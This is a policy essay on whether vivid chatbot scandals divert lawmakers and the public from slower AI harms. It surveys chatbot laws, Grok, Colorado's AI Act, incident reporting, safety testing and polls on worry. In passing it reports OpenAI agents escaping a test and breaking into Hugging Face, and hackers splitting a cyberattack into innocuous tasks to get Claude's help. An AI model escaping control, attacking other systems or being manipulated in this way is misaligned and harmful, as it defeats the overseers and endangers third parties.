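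The clearest figures on skill loss come from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths in the bowel. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The doctors were experienced specialists. A patient whose growth was missed would have been told the examination was clear, so the decline could be noticed only by comparing hundreds of examinations.

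The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop. Doctors also tend to find more growths while the AI is switched on, so patients might still be better off overall. The result fits one step in the theory, that people lose skill after handing work to a machine. Testing the next step would require finding out whether the doctors recovered their skill after a few months without the AI, and whether any clinic would be willing to switch it off for that long.

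## Which risks lawmakers and safety testers acted on

Two teenagers' deaths have shaped much of the AI legislation that American states have written since 2024, whereas a gradual loss of skill or political influence gives lawmakers no single event to respond to.

### Two deaths and a California law

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. Adam Raine, aged 16, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents claim in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped him plan it. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, which argues against heavy regulation, recounts both cases. Neither death became national news until the family sued, Setzer's mother in October 2024 and Raine's parents in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying ChatGPT had urged Raine many times to seek help. Character.AI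 agreed in January 2026 to settle with Setzer's mother, so a jury is unlikely to decide whether its chatbot caused her son's death.

California state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill on companion chatbots (SB 243) in January 2025, three months after the first lawsuit, and Setzer's mother campaigned for it. Raine's parents sued after the bill was introduced but before the legislature's final votes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October. The law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours.

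SB 243 also requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the number of dangerous conversations from OpenAI's figures, so regular reports from several companies would be an improvement. The reports would still be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the software reacts to harmless remarks.

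New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine also passed chatbot laws in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) adds that Illinois and Nevada regulated AI in mental health care without defining chatbots. By March 2026 families had filed 13 lawsuits over chatbots. Most of the plaintiffs were parents whose children had harmed themselves or tried to.

### How many chatbot laws there are

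The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, tracked 98 chatbot bills in 34 states during 2026, along with three federal proposals. Its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in late August, five of them from 2025. California added at least two more on 10 September, one on companion chatbots and one imposing a four-year ban on toys containing chatbots. That makes at least 13 new laws in 12 states in 2026, and at least 18 in 15 states since the start of 2025.

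Published counts differ slightly. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that passed such laws in the first half of 2026 but names only eleven, including California, whose law was from 2025.

These laws are the best evidence so far for the claim of influence, because the bills match the lawsuits in both content and timing. Plaintiffs alleged that chatbots were designed to create emotional dependence and lacked age checks, and Future of Privacy Forum found both concerns in the bills. Republicans introduced 46% of the bills and Democrats 53%, so the concern was bipartisan.

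There were fewer separate responses than laws, though. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) compared eleven states' laws and a pending one in Hawaii and found that all of them share a basic structure, with a few rules for every user and additional protections for minors. Legislators evidently drew on one another's bills as well as on the news.

In March 2026 none of the bills would have limited the length of a session or automatically ended a risky conversation. But California's new companion law, SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law" (presumably after Raine), limits children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). It also switches off the chatbot's long-term memory for children, with some exceptions from the age of 16, and only a parent can change these settings. Companies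 must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot and pay for independent child safety audits, the latter according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026).

A time limit addresses dependence that builds up over weeks, which is hard to show in a quote, but it does not prevent a single shocking reply. Here, a few highly visible cases led lawmakers to address a less visible harm in the same product.

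Newsom also signed a law that bans infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised feeds for users under 16. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* (2026) and Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) both reported the chatbot and social media laws as one story. A joint package would be surprising if chatbots had displaced concern about recommender systems.

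### Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also posts publicly on his social network X. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for about 16 hours, that had made Grok imitate users' extremist posts. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, mainly for insulting President Erdoğan, and Poland said it would complain to the European Commission. Some members of the US Congress wrote letters. Less than a week after the posts appeared, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

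Few chatbot outputs have been more quotable than this one, but it led to no notable new law. Around the turn of the year Grok caused a second scandal by editing photographs of real women and children to undress or sexualise them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

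Governments reacted much faster this time. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, while Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations. That month the US Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would make sexual forgeries a civil offence, according to Reason. The Senate had already passed an earlier version in 2024, so Grok can at most have revived the bill.

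Both scandals involved the same chatbot on the same public network. The main difference was that the images had identifiable victims, some of them children, while the antisemitic posts insulted millions of people but singled out few. Lawmakers therefore seem to care more about whether a chatbot's output has identifiable victims than about how quotable it is.

The European Commission's investigation of the second scandal, over fake nude pictures, also led it to widen an existing inquiry into X's recommender system, which was moving to a version based on Grok.

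| Event | Became widely known | Legal response |
|---|---|---|
| Setzer's death, February 2024 | October 2024, through a lawsuit | SB 243, signed October 2025 |
| Raine's death, April 2025 | August 2025, through a lawsuit | SB 1119, signed September 2026 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Within hours | A partial block in Turkey and complaints elsewhere; no notable new law |
| Grok's sexualised images, winter 2025–26 | Within days | Investigations from January 2026; an EU ban that applies from December 2026 |
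| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | July 2026 | Bills in Congress from July 2026 |

### Colorado and Europe retreat on automated decisions

In May 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI used in decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of system predictive AI. The law required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. The legislature delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, then replaced it with a new law (SB 26-189), which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May.

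ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. The law keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that consumers get specific rights when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge delays it.

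Colorado kept the disclosure requirement, which would tell a rejected job applicant that software played a part and help her complain. It removed the requirement that companies assess each year whether their software treats any group unfairly. That assessment was the part of the law most likely to find a hidden pattern of unfair treatment, because an applicant sees only her own result.

Polis also signed a strict chatbot law (HB 1263) in 2026, the same year he signed weaker rules for hidden decisions. Attention to chatbots is unlikely to explain the weaker rules, because the push to change the 2024 law came first. Polis signed that law with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He and other leaders called for changes immediately afterwards, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), five months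 before Setzer's mother sued. Attempts to amend the law in 2025 mostly failed, apart from a delay. A working group appointed by Polis then wrote the proposal that legislators adopted almost word for word.

Lawmakers also faced outside pressure. xAI sued to block the original law, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while the replacement was pending. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) also mentions industry criticism and an executive order from President Trump against state AI laws. Chatbot scandals may have made it politically easier to drop the duty of care, because legislators could still say they acted on AI, but nothing in this record shows that they reasoned that way. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) described broad support in both parties for the change.

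The European Union's Digital Omnibus, a law in force since July 2026, similarly delayed rules on less visible AI harms and banned a highly visible one. It amended the AI Act, which requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for uses it treats as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The Omnibus postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, from 2 December 2026, a year before the main high-risk rules apply.

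The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, before Grok's image scandal, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Legislators added the image ban after the scandal, which probably explains the ban but can't explain the proposal to delay.

### What incident-reporting rules leave out

Requiring companies to report failures could reveal harm that journalists miss. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, major disruption of infrastructure and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Such breaches could include discrimination by a hiring tool. But the deadline, normally 15 days at most, starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a company that never compares how its tool treats different groups may never notice discrimination. The postponement of the high-risk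 rules probably also delays much of the reporting.

The one-system assumption that Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise in the Commission's draft guidance leaves a further gap. If ten vendors' hiring tools all reject the same applicant, each vendor's tool made only one rejection, so no vendor would have an obvious incident to report. The draft also has no formal route for reports from users, researchers or whistleblowers, who might be the only people to notice that all the tools rejected the same person.

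The critics cite a 2025 cyberattack to show how dividing a harmful act into steps can hide the harm. State-linked hackers split the attack into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude and withheld the full context. The critics argue that no single task would clearly have counted as a reportable incident under the draft guidance. Their criticism dates from January 2026, and the final guidance may be better.

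California's main reporting law, SB 53, has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. It covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from a loss of control or stolen model weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

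Michigan's fraud software shows how much that threshold can miss. If each of the 40,000 people whom the state falsely accused had lost $10,000, an invented figure, the total would be $400 million, less than half the threshold. Those losses would have accumulated over about two years of separate decisions. The software also wasn't an advanced general-purpose model. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, since it injured nobody. Lawmakers deliberately limited SB 53 to disasters, but no general US law requires reports of harm that builds up slowly.

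### Lobbying, children and the cost of compliance

If chatbot scandals didn't cause the retreat on automated decisions, lawmakers still found chatbots easier to regulate, and there are several plausible reasons.

Lobbying is the most obvious explanation in Colorado. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, wrote that more than 150 industry lobbyists had "apparently" worked against the state's law. Her March essay also described the law as already stripped down, although the legislature didn't vote on the replacement until May, so the number needs some caution. Her explanation still makes sense, because banks, insurers, landlords, hospitals and ordinary employers all use automated decisions, and a duty of care gives them all a reason to object. Fewer companies make companion chatbots. However, technology companies also lobbied hard against child safety rules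 in California, and they lost.

The other obvious reason for these laws is concern for children. Most chatbot laws protect minors much more strongly than adults, although an adult in crisis can receive the same harmful reply. If lawmakers were mainly reacting to shocking text, they would have less reason to treat adults so differently. California's limits on feeds likewise protect users under 16. Concern for children can explain attention to both chatbots and feeds, whether or not anyone can quote the output.

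Chatbot rules are also fairly easy to write and obey. A programmer can spend an afternoon adding a reminder that appears every three hours, and a regulator can check it by opening the app. Complying with a duty to prevent discrimination requires statistics. To detect a gap between interviewing 30% of one group and 25% of another, an employer would need about 16 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² = 1,280 applicants in each group, by the rule of thumb used for feed experiments, where 0.2 is the variance. A company with 200 applicants a year couldn't tell whether its hiring tool was fair, and might reasonably object to a law that required it to.

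SB 1119 weakens the argument about cost, because the audits, risk assessments and age checks it requires are expensive. This suggests that states begin with cheap rules and add costly ones once they have public support.

Lawmakers can also act on hidden decisions when an organised group demands it. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 947), which stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. The state's union federation sponsored the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. That month he signed the chatbot law SB 243 but vetoed a stricter chatbot bill for children, so his vetoes don't show a simple preference for chatbot rules.

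The word "solely" could make the new law weak, since a manager might comply by approving every recommendation without reading it. Still, workers had unions to speak for them and didn't need a shocking transcript, whereas people rejected by a shared algorithm have no such organisation.

### The turn to agents and catastrophe

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down advanced systems. They had probably begun drafting it before the admission. The link is clearer for the Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September, because its sponsors cited the break-in. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes these and other proposals:

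| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Require audits of large developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Ask the national standards institute for guidelines on finding, tracking and controlling agents |
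| Bill planned by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Permanently ban superintelligent AI |

Lawmakers introduced bills on agents within weeks, although many agent errors leave only a line in a log. This is strong evidence that lawmakers care about more than what chatbots say. However, the bills concern agents that attack other systems or escape control, not errors such as a wrong refund. The guidelines on agents might help a little with such errors, because they would cover how organisations track agents and monitor their actions. A company that kept good records to catch a rogue agent could also choose to check them for misdirected payments.

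These proposals face obstacles to becoming law. Trump dismissed the calls for regulation, and the House went into recess in mid-September until after the midterm elections. In mid-November, Londono (2026) still expected that new legislation would have to survive a presidential veto. He saw the veto as a useful restraint in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation.

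A draft bill by Anthropic raised a different concern, that rules for the most powerful models could override state laws. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft would leave states free to protect children and whistleblowers and would keep their common law on liability. The chatbot laws for minors would therefore probably stay in place. His examples didn't include state rules on automated decisions, so whether those survived would depend on how broadly a court read the final text.

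By October critics were saying that the fear of runaway AI was itself a diversion. That fear had grown sharply in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that such fears distract people from AI that does exactly what its owners want. Its main example is Lavender, a system that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli military used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The military has disputed his account. If he is right, the system caused enormous harm without malfunctioning, and an incident report limited to software faults might record nothing.

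Others had given the same warning for years before Coxon's posts had such an effect. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* attributes this to the industry having been allowed to set the terms of debate. A simpler possible explanation is that Coxon was an insider giving up his job when agents had already alarmed people. As with Sydney, a familiar complaint became news when a different person made it. Coxon's warning was also easy to quote, as Sydney's replies had been, though it came from a person rather than a chatbot.

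Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* (2026) makes the same charge but also says that the panic led to little legislation. If so, laws prompted by the panic can't have displaced many laws on everyday harms. The panic may still have taken newspaper space or lawmakers' time from those harms, but nobody has measured that here. California signed its law on automated firing three weeks after Coxon resigned, so at least one state could deal with an everyday harm during the panic.

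*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) makes a more careful version of the complaint. It compares lawmaking to programming, where hasty fixes pile up until each new feature is harder to add than the last. It argues that Congress never passed suitable laws for data brokers, cloud services, search engines and app stores, and is now adding quick rules for advanced AI on top of those gaps. AI companies depend on these markets for training data, computing power and customers, but a law about catastrophic risk would leave the markets as they are. The neglect is decades old, so neither chatbots nor extinction warnings can have started it, although a rush to regulate a handful of companies could prolong it.

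### What safety tests cover

Lawmakers increasingly ask companies to test their systems, so it matters what the tests can detect. A chat test sends a model a prompt and checks the reply, while an agent test gives the model tools and checks what it does. To learn about effects after deployment, researchers have to follow people or institutions that use a system.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* that testing only the model misses most of what harms children. They collected 1,331 reported incidents involving minors, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor, and assigned each one main cause.

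| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Faults in the model's behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Invented facts, the classic chatbot error, were the main cause in only 47 cases. In a typical misuse case in Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards for its users' wellbeing could not have protected them. Near Baltimore in 2025, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. This ordinary mistake became serious because nobody at the school checked the alert before the police responded.

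Setzer's death also shows a limit of judging chatbot replies one at a time. Jiao and colleagues point out that a long relationship with a chatbot can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a rule. A hypothetical teenager might receive 100 replies a day for 90 days. A test that scores each reply separately could pass all 9,000 without showing whether he had stopped seeing his friends. Setzer's death, the most visible chatbot tragedy, may therefore have involved a less visible failure that the transcript shows only in part.

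Better model tests might prevent more than 15% of incidents, because testing can also catch some of the failures that the study attributes to deployment. One of its examples is Snapchat's My AI, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A journalist found this by testing the chatbot, and Snap could have done the same. The people who sorted the incidents also agreed only moderately about causes, with a reliability score of 0.67. Researchers usually want more than 0.80 for firm conclusions.

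Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total, and compulsive use for 79. The study acknowledges that its collection has the same bias as the incident databases it draws on, so these proportions can't show which harm is more common. Because the study counts incidents rather than tests, its claim that most safety practice covers only the model needs support from elsewhere.

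Several surveys of tests and research provide some evidence of which risks received attention. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted published safety evaluations by whether they examined the model's outputs, people's use of it or its effects on society. The great majority examined outputs. The survey predates most of today's agents, so it can't show how companies test now.

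The closest count of research papers is by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, who in 2025 examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six universities. They classed 1,178, about 12%, as work on safety and reliability. They found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. They also found gaps in research on medicine, finance and addictive features.

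Diversion would produce this kind of shift, but shocking chatbot replies may not be the cause. Companies have their own reasons to prefer such work, since they control their models before release and can publish results without revealing how customers behave. The sample also includes only papers on generative AI, so it leaves out most research on feeds, credit scores and older hiring tools. Like the news searches that omitted "algorithm", it can't show whether researchers neglected those systems.

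Agents have received more tests since then, including the one that OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026. Much less is public about the agents that companies sell. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by researchers at several universities, examined 30 of them and found that the developers of 25 had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. It found no information about outside testing for 23. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, which would protect customers a little but leave everyone else unable to judge how safe the agents are.

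Researchers can test how chatbots affect users. In 2025 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a four-week trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT in randomly assigned ways, such as by text or by voice. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence. The researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The trial also included only adults and was too short to follow a relationship as long as Setzer's.

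## Surveys of concern and experiments on diversion

If chatbot scandals have drawn concern away from less visible failures, surveys should show some sign of it. Researchers have asked AI specialists and the public what they worry about, and a few have tested whether worry about one danger reduces worry about another.

### What the specialists ranked highest

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other participants' anonymous responses. Before the second and third rounds, participants saw charts of the earlier ratings and the written reasons for them. The first round took place in September 2025 and the other two in October and November, and 214 people completed all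 three.

The list of 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. For example, an expert who put 10 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 10 on catastrophic would give the risk an average severity of 3.1. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy around the world.

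Experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under the first assumption.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | Same, with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
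| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive pressure between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The order within this group means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The group includes two structural risks, competitive pressure and power centralisation. Inequality and unemployment ranked outside the top five for severity, but experts gave them an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with pragmatic measures in place.

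Toxic content, the category that covers abusive or dangerous chatbot replies, didn't make the top five either. One participant thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, though another pointed out that it had already led to deaths. False information, which includes claims that chatbots make up, did make the top five, but participants interpreted the category broadly. One justified a high rating by pointing to scams, which the study lists as a separate risk.

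Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody took new measures. The threshold for catastrophe applies to total harm over five years, which makes these estimates less extraordinary than they sound. A harm that cost the world $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion by 2030, and at least two participants seem to have reasoned this way. California's SB 53 counts only the damage from a single incident.

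### Whether salience affects specialists too

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of AI risks and to choose up to three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but 8th among top concerns. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so 111 people rated overreliance, 80 rated power centralisation and 58 rated toxic content. All the experts could choose any risk as a top concern.

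Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks outside their own field because those risks were salient. Overreliance, which the study defines to include emotional dependence and inappropriate relationships with AI, is the risk that most closely matches the stories about Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. The timing also fits, since the first round began a month after Raine's parents sued OpenAI.

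They also suggest that experts may have cared about harms that the severity scale didn't capture. There is good reason to believe this, because the scale covers ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not mental health or loneliness. The harm to a teenager who gave up his friends for a chatbot would rate very low on it unless he was physically hurt. Overreliance could therefore rank low for severity and high for concern even if nobody had read about Setzer or Raine.

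The study's data are public, so someone could test the two explanations. If headlines mainly sway outsiders, experts who claimed no knowledge of overreliance should have chosen it as a top concern more often than those who claimed some. If the severity scale is the problem, the experts who claimed some knowledge should have chosen it at least as often as the others.

Salience could also have made the slow harms rank too low. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophic security failure than a catastrophic but gradual change in society. Even so, 23.5% of experts chose power centralisation as a top concern, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

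These specialists clearly hadn't forgotten about structural risk. But they had all worked on AI risk for years or published on it, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. They are also used to distrusting good stories. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one interviewee said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligent machines easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk.

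### What the public worries about

In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts similar questions, and published the results in April 2025. The table shows the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned.

| Possible harm | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Biased decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
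| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |

The public was as concerned about biased decisions as the experts were, even though such decisions rarely produce text that can be quoted. The two groups differed widely on jobs and human contact, which change slowly. The public therefore seems to worry about more than what a chatbot might say.

Another Pew survey, of 5,023 adults in June 2025, asked people who considered AI's risks to society high to explain why in their own words. The most common reason, given by about a quarter of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. An open question tests salience better than a list does, because people have to think of the risk themselves. Most of these respondents had presumably seen shocking chatbot stories, but they were more likely to mention a gradual loss than the harms in those stories.

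Polls that ask people to rate each risk separately tend to find high concern about nearly everything. In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 Americans found that 77% worried about AI being used to cause political chaos, 71% about too many people losing their jobs permanently, roughly two-thirds about AI companions replacing relationships, and 61% about AI's electricity use. Someone can worry about all four, so the answers don't show which one they would deal with first.

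The two polls also give different figures for concern about jobs, 71% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 56% in Pew's. Pew's figure counts only people who were extremely or very concerned, so the difference does not show that worry about jobs rose by 15 points in a year. The question a poll asks limits what it can show about diversion.

| Kind of question | What it can show | Could it reveal diversion? |
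|---|---|---|
| Rate how concerned you are about each risk | Whether people take a risk seriously | Only if one rating falls as another rises |
| Choose the risks that concern you most | People's priorities | Yes, if researchers repeat it after a scandal |
| Name a risk in your own words | What comes to mind unprompted | Partly, but it measures salience more than priority |
| Divide a budget among several risks | What people would give up | Yes, most directly |

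None of these surveys took place after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Delphi study finished eight months before the break-in. To find out whether the break-in diverted concern, a pollster would have to repeat an old question word for word. The evidence of diversion would be a fall in concern about something other than agents, such as a drop from 55% to 45% in the share of people very worried about biased decisions. Even then, a new law or more familiarity with AI might explain the drop, so it would help to survey the same people both times.

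Another kind of survey tests which messages make people want to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents. In every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least. This fits lawmakers' strong preference for protecting minors. It also suggests that a frightening subject doesn't necessarily capture attention, and that people respond more to a danger they can connect with their own lives.

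### Reading about extinction

The best-known experiment on diversion tests a related claim, that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this claim prominently when it urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, and the fourth read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style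 of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants to rate existential risks, immediate harms and benefits by whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people, readers of those stories should have rated immediate harms lower than people who read nothing.

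Headlines about existential risk mostly did not divert concern from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12 points, but the 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

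That correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough to produce three or four false positives by chance alone.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment tested for the same effect and found a rise of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from no effect. The published figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, but a fall of 0.1 is still possible.

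In the third experiment, all four groups thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Three features limit what the experiment can show about chatbots:

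- The headlines were about existential risk. None of the groups read a transcript like Kevin Roose's conversation with Sydney.
- The immediate harms included misinformation, which chatbots can produce in plain sight, as well as bias in automated decisions, which people rarely see. A shift in concern from the second to the first could have left the overall rating unchanged.
- People could raise every rating at once without giving anything up. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the outcomes, which is closer to a test of priorities, but they based their main conclusion on the separate ratings.

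Five headlines in one day are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. Still, three large preregistered experiments are much better evidence than the anecdotes usually offered to show distraction. Anyone who claims that chatbot scandals have reduced people's worry about other AI harms now has to explain why those scandals would affect people differently from stories about extinction.

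### The finite pool of worry

The idea that people can worry only so much is older than the debate about AI. The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events, and Elke Weber later applied the idea to climate change as the "finite pool of worry". She pointed to farmers in Argentina whose worry about politics fell as their worry about the climate rose. If the idea is right, a new danger reduces concern about old ones even when those haven't changed.

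COVID-19 was an unusually strong test of whether a new threat reduces concern about existing ones, since it frightened people all over the world within weeks. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed British residents about climate change in April 2019 and questioned 1,858 of them again in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had declined, and participants considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19.

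However, Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh studied Twitter posts from 2019 to 2021 and found fewer about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were high. They interpreted this as support for the finite pool of worry. But someone who stops posting about a danger may be as afraid of it as before, so the posts are better evidence about attention than about worry.

In a 2023 paper, Matthew Sisco, Weber and others used surveys and social media data to study attention and worry separately. They found evidence of a limited pool of attention but little evidence of a limited pool of worry. People who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too, perhaps because anxiety about one threat makes others seem more worrying. This resembles the rise in concern about immediate harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment.

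Attention, unlike worry, is limited by time. A person who spends an hour reading about the chatbot Sydney can't spend the same hour reading about benefits software. But that hour might otherwise have gone to football, so we can't infer from a limit on total attention which subject receives less of it.

### Disasters during the Olympics

The clearest evidence that attention to one story can reduce the money spent on another problem comes from disaster relief. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002 to test whether the American government was less likely to send help when television news was dominated by other stories.

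Journalists cover the worst disasters and governments help with them, so a link between coverage and relief could simply reflect how bad the disasters were. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore needed something that changed the coverage without changing the need for help. They used the Olympic Games and a daily measure of how many minutes the evening news gave to its top three stories. Other news, such as a sports result or a celebrity trial, can reduce coverage of an earthquake without changing its severity.

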